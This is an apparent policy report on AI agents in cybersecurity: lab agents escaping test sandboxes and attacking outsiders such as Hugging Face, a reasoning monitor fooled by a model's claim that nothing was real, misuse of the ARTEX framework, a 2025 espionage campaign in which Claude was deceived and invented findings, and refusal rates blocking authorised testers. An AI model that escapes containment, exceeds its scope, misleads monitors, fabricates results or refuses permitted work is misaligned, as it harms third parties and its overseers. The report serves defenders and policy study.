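Two later experiments help to separate the effect of the model from that of the set-up. Anthropic put several models in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI changed the set-up by adding the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that this could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. Both results come from simulations, and Anthropic warns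 that its models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated. The results suggest that testers can prevent most such behaviour by setting up the test well, and that even a newer model is far too unreliable to be the only safeguard.

Anthropic found that a monitor that checked the model's reasoning for reckless behaviour would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably. An agent's explanation could mislead a human approver in the same way, so the facts in an approval request should come from a source other than the model.

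### Why one run in 23,500 says little about commercial tests

Six runs out of 141,006 is a rate of about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. BTW Media warns against treating the total as the basis for a failure rate, because the runs differed in model, configuration and opportunity. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The chance that a run harms an outsider depends on two things:

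P(harm) = P(a way out exists) × P(the agent takes it, given that it exists)

The agents went wrong in 0.004% of all runs, but they had both the means and a reason to do so only when the connection was open and the model couldn't reach its practice target. If 600 runs met both conditions, the agents went wrong in 1% of those runs. If only 60 did, the rate was 10%.

In a commercial test, the agent nearly always has a route to outside systems, because it works on a live network connected to suppliers and the internet. AISI's exercise was closer to these conditions, since its agents had internet access. Of its runs, 8% included an unsanctioned action, about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate, though AISI counted attempts as well as successful intrusions.

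A testing firm that made 200 independent runs a year at Anthropic's rate would have less than a 1% chance of harming an outsider that year. If the rate were 1% per run, the chance would be 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

A commercial test could also be safer than these figures suggest. It normally has a written scope, which Anthropic's prompts lacked. The firm can also block forbidden addresses and use a model with its safeguards on. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three main incidents, but a firm may need to turn such safeguards off if they also block authorised attacks.

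The number of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic's first search missed the January case, and four of the original six runs repeated one flawed challenge, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. With the January case, there are seven runs among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search, or about one in 69 million. That rate is even less informative than the count, because most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking.

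### California's suit and the question of responsibility

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The suit seeks civil penalties. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that it also alleges OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times.

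The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. California's case seems to depend more on what OpenAI knew about the danger beforehand. This may avoid the problem of proving knowledge under laws like the UK's Computer Misuse Act, since perhaps nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face.

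OpenAI's own reports support part of that case. Staff had seen forbidden internet access in May, the June alert had led responders to the message board, and the July outage had shown that agents could take over an internal service. Agents had also used Hugging Face users' login details in May, though OpenAI may have learned of this only afterwards. However, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about before it restarted the tests, and the agents then escaped through previously unknown flaws. The evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen another escape is therefore stronger than the evidence that it could have foreseen a large attack on Hugging Face.

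OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic, Meta and AISI had similar problems, but on the evidence so far, none had as many warnings or an attack on the same scale. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

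Other states had acted earlier. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand by 15 states on 3 August, and Alabama issued a subpoena later that month. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said the company strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

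The suit is a warning to commercial testers not to ignore alerts. A firm's contract with its client doesn't bind a third party whose server the agent attacks. If the firm's logs show that staff saw the agent leave its scope and let it continue, the third party's lawyers will probably begin their case with that evidence.

Accountability also depends on whether anyone outside the company learns of an incident. According to Willison (2026), Google knew in July that its Gemini models had broken into real companies during tests but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google's reason was that the models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they identified a target as a real company. This standard lets a company judge for itself whether it harmed others, and the owners of the affected systems may never get the chance to check.

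Independent investigators can help, but those who examined the Hugging Face attack had only six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, and their remit did not cover how well its safeguards worked. There was too much material to read by hand, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They caught several mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, initially for eight weeks. It will have access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees, who may share confidential information.

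## ARTEX, a testing framework used by researchers and attackers

In October 2026, an AI agent took customer data from the software company WorkOS. The agent ran on ARTEX, a free penetration-testing framework that thieves and spies were using in the same weeks. AI laboratories could trace their accidents through their own records, but WorkOS didn't know who was running the agent.

### Who made ARTEX and who still distributes it

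ARTEX (no known relation to Stanford's ARTEMIS) is a scaffold, so it needs a language model from another company, such as Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek. The operator sets a goal, and a main agent assigns work to planners and workers, which share what they learn about the target. The agents can choose and carry out every step on their own, but an operator can also intervene.

A developer with the username Autumn-27 published the ARTEX code on GitHub on 26 July 2026, according to *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (Zorz, 2026). The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026). The stated aim was to help organisations test and improve their security.

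Attackers were using ARTEX by August. On 7 October, the US security company CrowdStrike linked it to thefts of data from South Korean financial firms. The next day, the developer announced that the project would become closed-source, with no more public versions or support, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer opposed illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it, writing that malicious use ran "entirely counter to my original intent" (quoted in Cox, 2026, *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*).

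By then, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies. Several people still distribute the tool, and *I'm not going to remove the repository* (Cox, 2026) takes its title from one distributor's refusal. The FBI's alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), reports that a paid version is also in circulation. It cites researchers who found more than 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet in early November. That count includes consoles run for any purpose, whether authorised tests, research or theft.

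### What happened at WorkOS

WorkOS sells sign-in and account-management software to other developers. On 25 October, the agent first got into a WorkOS internal tool that sales staff used to look up customers and that drew on several other systems. It copied records in bulk on 30 October. After the copying had ended, an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and the company cut the tool off from the internet.

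The records contained names, contact details, account histories, and summaries and excerpts of sales calls and support conversations. WorkOS found no sign that the agent had reached its main product.

WorkOS published the first public notice, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), on 2 November. By then, investigators knew that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework. In the notice, the company discussed the "rise of agentic attacks", linked to reports on hostile uses of ARTEX and warned customers to watch for fraudulent messages. A security researcher then contacted the company and accepted responsibility.

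WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) says the intrusion "wasn't the work of an actor with malicious intent". The evidence is stronger for some parts of that account than for others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent got in on 25 October and copied records on 30 October | WorkOS's investigation of its own systems |
| Only sales and support data were affected | WorkOS's investigation, which an outside forensics firm validated |
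| The researcher's agent was responsible | The researcher's technical records matched WorkOS's logs, and the forensics firm agreed |
| The agent had escaped from an isolated benchmark test | The researcher's account |
| The researcher didn't intend to reach WorkOS | The researcher's account |
| The researcher deleted the data and shared it with nobody | The researcher's account |

WorkOS can tell from its logs which requests arrived and when, but not what the researcher had told the agent to do. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) is more careful than the company and presents the escape as the researcher's claim. The claim is still plausible, because agents had escaped test environments at several AI laboratories earlier in the year, and a thief would have had little reason to come forward. But someone who expected investigators to find them might also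 offer an innocent explanation.

Five days passed between the first access and the bulk copying, so either one run continued for most of that time or the agent reached the tool in more than one run. Either way, the researcher had several days to spot the activity, but made contact only after the company published its notice. WorkOS's account of the attribution doesn't name the benchmark or the model, or explain how the agent got out.

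### Four ordinary weaknesses

WorkOS lists four gaps in its own protections. The tool was reachable from the internet when it should not have been. It accepted a weak, predictable credential meant only for development. It did not limit how fast a user could request records, and the company's monitoring did not detect the activity for five days. WorkOS had already moved most of its internal tools to a newer platform with better controls, but not this one.

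A person without AI could have got in the same way. If the researcher had contained the agent better, it would not have reached WorkOS. Better controls at WorkOS would also have kept it out, and probably many criminals too. After the incident, WorkOS began using ARTEX to test its own internet-facing systems, according to Zorz. This is one of the few publicly known authorised uses of ARTEX.

### The Vapor Panda campaign

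CrowdStrike describes a much larger operation by a Chinese-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda. The group used one ARTEX controller against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. Its targets included foreign ministries, US defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine of these organisations, where they installed a backdoor, a hidden means of getting back in. It also saw them trying passwords at 12 or more others, according to Zorz's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). Nine is 4.5% of the 200, but this isn't a success rate, because CrowdStrike may have missed some intrusions and the attackers may barely have touched some of the organisations. The nine intrusions could also be serious despite being few. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike*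 (2026) lists extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, a probable one at the foreign ministry of a third, and another at an interior ministry in the Middle East.

The operator chose the targets and goals, while the model, mostly DeepSeek, decided which commands to run. Transcripts also show the operator giving instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 with login keys that the victim had probably never changed. The agent used the keys to read officials' email, so its success depended partly on information the operator supplied.

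When one route failed, the agents tried another. In one intrusion, the planners alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 19 times what GPT-6.2 Astra used in its median run on AISI's hardest simulated network. The two totals may not count tokens the same way, but the gap suggests that some attackers are willing to use far more tokens than a typical test allows.

CrowdStrike got its evidence through a mistake by the attackers, whose controller intermittently exposed their tools, target files and agent transcripts. These are good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of who gave the orders. Instructions in Chinese don't identify a particular group or show that a government was behind it. The choice of targets better supports a link to Vapor Panda, which had mostly pursued governments, think tanks and energy companies since 2021, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). Bot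 Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press report it summarises cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

A second Chinese group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX to attack customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service. The attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they gained privileged access to some organisations' systems.

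### The attacks on South Korean banks

At least nine South Korean banks were targets of attempted or successful cyberattacks from late September, according to their own disclosures or local media. It isn't certain that ARTEX was involved in all of them. The police opened an investigation in October. According to the FBI, about 67,000 people had personal information stolen in the ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions.

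CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) traced the campaign through associated infrastructure. Despite the "unknown" in the title, the company also said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code, and that the motive was probably financial. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman said the ministry was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

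If the description of the suspect is right, the case supports the FBI's warning that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run complex attacks on many targets. But the suspect's age is not evidence of their skill, and they also had a second AI tool. Reuters names both tools but does not describe how the suspect divided the work between them, so the case is weaker evidence about delegation than the Vapor Panda transcripts.

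### The same tool with three different purposes

| | WorkOS | Vapor Panda | South Korean banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the owner authorise it? | No | No | No |
| Apparent intent | Benchmark test, by the researcher's account | Espionage | Theft of personal data, probably for money |
| Known harm | Customer contact and communication records copied | Nine organisations entered, including foreign ministries | About 67,000 people's personal information taken |
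| Evidence of who did it | Researcher came forward with matching records | Exposed controller and transcripts | Infrastructure linked to the campaign |
| Evidence of intent | The researcher's word | Targets, backdoors and the operator's instructions | The data taken and CrowdStrike's assessment |

None of the three owners gave permission, so the WorkOS intrusion was not an authorised test, even if the intentions behind it were good. Intent still affects the risk to customers, who are safer if a researcher deleted their phone numbers than if a thief sold them. But customers can't verify where their data went.

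### What defenders can infer from an intrusion

WorkOS's first notice shows how little investigators can learn about a person from the tool they use. Investigators recognised an attack framework within three days but learned the intrusion's purpose only when the researcher contacted them. If the researcher had stayed silent, the intrusion would probably have been recorded as another hostile use of AI, and other accidents may already be counted as attacks in the statistics.

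The agent's behaviour is also an unreliable guide to intent. Bulk copying of customer records looks like theft, but the agent may have mistaken the records for part of a test. A backdoor suggests that someone plans to return, but an agent may also install one because a benchmark rewards it for keeping access.

Labels on the traffic don't reliably show whether a researcher or an attacker is using ARTEX either. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) lists signs of ARTEX, such as its name in the text that identifies a program to a server. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.) But attackers can change this text, and some traffic carries reassuring words such as "authorized". The FBI also advises organisations to check suspicious internet addresses before blocking them, because a cloud provider may have since reassigned an address to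 a harmless customer.

An invented example shows how much such a label is worth. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 ARTEX intrusions are stray tests and 900 are attacks, and that half of the tests and a quarter of the attacks carry the word "authorized". That makes 50 labelled tests and 225 labelled attacks, so the chance that a labelled intrusion is a test is:

50 / (50 + 225) ≈ 18%

With the label, the chance that the connection belongs to a tester rises from 10% to 18%, which is still too low to justify leaving it open. If attackers copied the label as often as testers used it, the chance would stay at 10%.

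A defender can more easily find out whether the activity is part of a test the company ordered. In a threat-led test, the control group can ask the testers whether the traffic is theirs. If it isn't, nobody at the company has authorised it, and the team should cut it off whether it is an accident or an attack.

Defenders may have little time to respond. The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft describes one agent that went from searching GitHub for leaked passwords and keys to stealing data in five minutes, according to Zorz. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the FBI's latest advice therefore combines automatic containment with human approval for payments. This division is sensible because a company can restore a disconnected account within minutes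 but may never recover a payment.

Defenders can establish intent later, and doing so requires different evidence. A researcher who claims an accident could produce the original task, the test's configuration and the agent's full transcript. If the agent used a model on a company's servers, defenders could check the researcher's account against that company's records, which the researcher can't alter. Defenders also have to avoid blaming ARTEX for incidents without evidence. The FBI's November alert came out during a run of failures at Microsoft, US banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, but *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking them to the tool.

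### Does releasing such tools help defenders more?

Supporters of open release can point out that attackers had alternatives. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intrusions with similar frameworks. The security company Kaspersky reported in November that Chinese-speaking attackers broke into educational institutions by hand, then used another open-source testing framework, CyberStrikeAI, to take over administrators' accounts in three to four days. Attackers also misused older red-team tools that testers still value, such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. WorkOS could also adopt ARTEX within days of its own breach because the code was available.

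Vapor Panda also existed long before ARTEX, and its agents mostly used familiar techniques. CrowdStrike thinks the group adopted the tool to gain more access in less time, rather than to pursue a new mission. Releasing ARTEX caused only the harm that would not have happened without it, which is less than the total in the table above.

But more access in less time is a large advantage for an attacker. Vapor Panda could target more than 200 organisations in 11 days and ignore the failures. A company that tests itself with ARTEX still has to confirm each finding and fix the weakness without breaking anything, and ARTEX can't do all of that at machine speed. Attackers also adopted ARTEX within weeks, before many companies could have evaluated an unfamiliar tool, let alone fixed the weaknesses it found.

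Even a small share of hostile users could therefore do a lot of damage. Suppose that 80 of the 1,600 exposed consoles (5%) each belonged to a different attacker, and that each attacker broke into nine organisations, for a total of 720. If each of the other 1,520 consoles was used to test one organisation, about twice as many organisations would have been tested as broken into. Releasing the framework would do more good than harm only if enough of those tests led to repairs that prevented serious attacks. The real balance could be better, because nine is probably too high for a typical attacker and a testing firm may serve many clients.

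The public record can't settle this because it contains far more failures than successes. Victims may have to disclose breaches, and security companies gain attention by describing attacks. A successful authorised test normally ends in a confidential report, and nobody can count the break-ins prevented by the resulting repairs. Testing firms could narrow the gap by publishing how many valid weaknesses ARTEX found for them, how many their clients fixed, and how often it went outside the authorised scope.

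The evidence is clearer that withdrawing a released tool does not keep it from attackers. The developer took ARTEX down about ten weeks after releasing it, and Vapor Panda's campaign began nine days after that. To keep such a tool from attackers, a developer has to restrict access from the first release, for example by giving it only to testing firms with verified identities and contracts. That restriction would also have shut out many small companies and independent researchers, including the researcher whose agent reached WorkOS.

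## The 2025 espionage campaign and limits on who may use strong models

ARTEX can't run without a language model, so the company that supplies the model has a chance to turn attackers away. In 2025, an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude showed that asking users what they intend reveals little. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began vetting users before letting them use the strongest models for hacking.

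### What Claude did and what people decided

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, about one in six targets was breached, but Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude and may have missed other intrusions.

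The group built a scaffold around Claude Code, mostly from freely available testing tools. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work on its own.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Which organisations to attack | People |
| How to survey a network and which weakness to try | Claude |
| Whether to go from surveying to breaking in | People, after reading Claude's findings |
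| Which stolen credentials opened which systems | Claude |
| Whether to use those credentials to move further into the network | People |
| Which stolen data had intelligence value | Claude |
| What to take and keep in the end | People |

These decisions took people very little time. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of data theft, the figures were two to six hours and five to 20 minutes. At the midpoints of these ranges, the operator supplied 4% or 5% of the combined time, well below the 10–20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to people. Anthropic inferred its estimate from the speed, volume and pattern of requests but doesn't give the calculation, so the 80–90% it attributes to Claude is best read as meaning most of the work.

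A careful testing firm might ask for human approval at similar points. The spies presumably did so for other reasons, such as avoiding detection, since they had little cause to worry about damage to their victims.

Claude also made mistakes that testing firms would recognise. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But false results matter less to a spy, who can discard them, than to a testing firm, which has to answer for every finding in its report.

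### Thin public evidence

Outside critics found the evidence for this account thin. Security companies that describe a hacking campaign usually publish technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses and the fingerprints of their files, so that others can search their own logs. Anthropic published no such traces, named no victims and didn't explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. It also stood to gain, since it sells AI and the report ends by urging security teams to use AI for defence.

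Some of these gaps may have innocent explanations. Much of the evidence was presumably in Anthropic's records of the group's sessions, and publishing those could have exposed victims or taught other attackers. The passage on invented results makes the report slightly more credible, since a company that wanted to exaggerate its model's power could have left it out.

Later reports make the account more plausible but don't confirm it. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the US consultancy Booz Allen, repeats Anthropic's version and adds that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. CrowdStrike's transcripts of the Vapor Panda campaign are better support because they show a similar division of work and come from a different company. But they show what was possible with newer models in October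 2026, so they can't establish how much Claude did a year earlier.

### Why a model can't check permission

Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, so the operators had to persuade it to take part. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be running defensive tests. The deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

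Claude had no reliable way to tell that the claim was false. The owner's permission is in a contract between the owner and the testers. A user can describe the contract or paste it into the conversation, but a criminal can invent one. The work doesn't show whether the user has permission either, because testers and criminals use the same methods.

A human tester with doubts can phone the client, but a model that has only the conversation must either trust the user or refuse. If its developer makes it more suspicious, it will help fewer criminals but also turn away more testers. To improve on this trade-off, someone has to check the user by other means.

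### From Project Glasswing to verified accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a scheme to limit who may use strong models in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April, it was planning to give a more permissive model to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who passed verification, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

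Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April, it announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

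By June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations. An independent check could confirm considerably fewer flaws. Curl's maintainers accepted only one of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in their Mythos scan.

Anthropic then released its strongest model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky security work. Vetted organisations can use Claude Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the current versions are the same underlying model, so vetted organisations get fewer restrictions but not a more capable model.

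### Who may do what in late 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic replaced its verification scheme with a three-tier one and moved Glasswing's members to the highest tier. OpenAI's scheme has two tiers and is now part of Daybreak, the company's range of security products. The table summarises the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and on OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main permitted work | Limits |
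|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming weaknesses | No default cap on users |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration tests and red-team operations, building attack tools | Up to 75 users |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Up to 25 users; review involves the US government |
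| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking fixes | Standard safeguards on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security assessments and vulnerability research | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with one strong proof of its work, such as CREST accreditation or recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. An in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Applicants for this tier must also run background checks and use phishing-resistant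 logins. Defense Access also requires these logins from 15 December.

Anthropic's bans on extortion, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data apply in every tier, even to approved users, so a red team imitating an extortion gang would have to simulate the final stage in some other way.

By default, Anthropic's approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval for each service. Its staff must operate the model and review everything the client receives, but Anthropic's published terms don't require a human to approve each action.

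OpenAI's terms are easier to misread. Its help page allows users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. But OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* limits access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". Companies that sell such services have to go through a separate partner programme.

Verification also affects client confidentiality. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some organisations have an exemption, but under the programme's terms it covers only internal use. Testing firms therefore have another reason to get a client's approval before using the model.

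### What verification leaves unchecked

Both schemes check who the user is and what kind of work they do, but neither routinely requires the owner of each target to confirm the test with the model's supplier. A verified tester can still mistype an address or approve the wrong option, and lying about their identity was not why testers went out of scope in the trial by Yu, Zhang and colleagues. Verification mainly makes it easier to find the person responsible and cut off their access.

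A supplier could ask the owner directly, for example by having it publish a one-time code on its website, as companies already do to prove that they control a web address. This would work for a public website but less well for a threat-led test, where the owner's security staff might see the code and realise that an attack was coming.

Verification would have made the 2025 campaign harder, because claiming to work for a security firm would not have been enough. The group would have needed a company with a year's history and certified staff, or a stolen account at a real one. A patient government could probably set up such a company, and the login rules are meant to prevent account theft. But an attacker may choose a different model. Vapor Panda's operator mostly used DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download.

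### Refusals that block authorised testers

In the Stanford trial, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task although the university had authorised it. The same underlying models did not refuse when run inside ARTEMIS, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the scaffold and its instructions. The refusals stopped two authorised tests but would not have stopped an attacker who happened to use a different scaffold. Suppliers have since added separate software that screens requests, which should be harder to avoid by accident.

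The newer safeguards still block a lot of legitimate work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports the share of advanced security requests that its models completed in an internal test.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

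For this kind of work, approval for the Blue tier made almost no difference. It may help much more with routine defensive tasks, which the test didn't cover. The figures measure willingness rather than skill. In another of OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than the ordinary model at finding and reporting vulnerabilities, apparently because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports.

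AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked one morning in spring, under the earlier scheme, and Anthropic approved that afternoon. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says high demand is making Red Team decisions take longer. Because a firm normally has to apply only once, the wait is an inconvenience for an established company but a serious problem for a new one whose first contract is about to start.

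Freelance testers can't apply as individuals for the Red tier at either company, and the tiers open to them don't cover full penetration tests. They can work for an approved firm, use the ordinary models and put up with refusals, or download a model that refuses less. Downloading a model also removes them from any supplier's monitoring, which is the opposite of what the schemes are meant to achieve.

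### The advantage for large firms

Restricting access also gives AI companies influence over who succeeds in the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. In August, OpenAI began letting companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build its models into their products and use them for customer work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Three of those five were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. A small testing firm may have to compete for clients against companies that had the strongest models months earlier.

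Anthropic's cap of 75 users slightly disadvantages large firms, because a consultancy with 500 testers can't give all of them access. Price is also less of a barrier than it was. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

Subsidies may help defenders with little money. OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that the subsidies will go to US organisations first and that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces already have approval. The subsidies aren't aimed at small testing firms, though these firms could benefit if their clients receive credits.

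A firm that depends on a restricted model can also lose access to it. Mythos 5 became temporarily unavailable in 2026 because of US export controls, and when the controls ended, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw a user's access at its discretion. A British testing firm in the middle of a 14-week attack phase would be wise to have a second model ready.

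### Four reasons for releasing ARTEMIS

Lin and colleagues chose to publish the code for their own tool. They argue that human testing is too expensive to do continuously and that many defenders can't get commercial agents such as XBOW's.

The ARTEMIS paper's first argument for release is that such agents are dual-use. This is true, but it doesn't favour release, because it leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more. The paper's argument about cost is stronger, because a charity that can't afford a professional test could run ARTEMIS for the price of the model, plus the cost of watching the agent and checking its findings.

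Lin and colleagues also argue that release adds little risk, because similar tools are already public and easy to build. The espionage campaign supports this, since the group behind it had built its own framework before theirs was published. But a free tool makes less difference to skilled spies than to people who couldn't have built one. The trial's results also weaken the argument, because ARTEMIS did much better than existing agents that ran on the same model. Any advantage it has over older tools is available to attackers as well as defenders. Each release also makes the next one look less important, so developers could justify a long series of releases without anyone weighing the total risk.

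Their third reason is that regulators need evidence. Regulators do need it, but most of that evidence is in the published results, such as the rates of false findings and the weaknesses the agents missed. If a regulator wanted to test the code itself, the researchers could supply it privately.

Reproducibility is the best of the four reasons. Other teams can run the same scaffold with newer models and see whether its strengths persist. But nobody can repeat the main comparison, because it took place on a live network whose weaknesses the university has since fixed. Sharing the code only with verified researchers would also have kept most of the scientific benefit, although it would have excluded some of the small defenders the release was meant to help.

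On balance, the release of ARTEMIS seems defensible for its time. It depended on commercial models, so a supplier that spotted an attacker could ban the account, as Anthropic did with the espionage group. That protection disappears once a downloadable model can do the same work.

Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, is a bigger step than releasing a scaffold. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models. But users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. Some developers' safeguards are weak to begin with. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

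### How long the restrictions keep attackers behind

Restricting access to a model helps only until an open-weight model, which anyone can download, catches up. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Barry estimated for the research group Epoch AI that the best open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

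Other measurements give a slightly shorter gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks. That is a gap of about five months, though neither model completed the hardest network.

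Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that it is no longer possible to keep these abilities away from attackers. That is probably right over a year or two. Whether a delay of a few months matters depends mostly on what defenders do with that time.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose a company fixes a constant share *p* of its remaining weaknesses each month. After a lead of *L* months, the share still open is:

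(1 − p)ᴸ

| Share fixed each month | Still open after four months | Still open after seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 48% |
| 30% | 24% | 8% |

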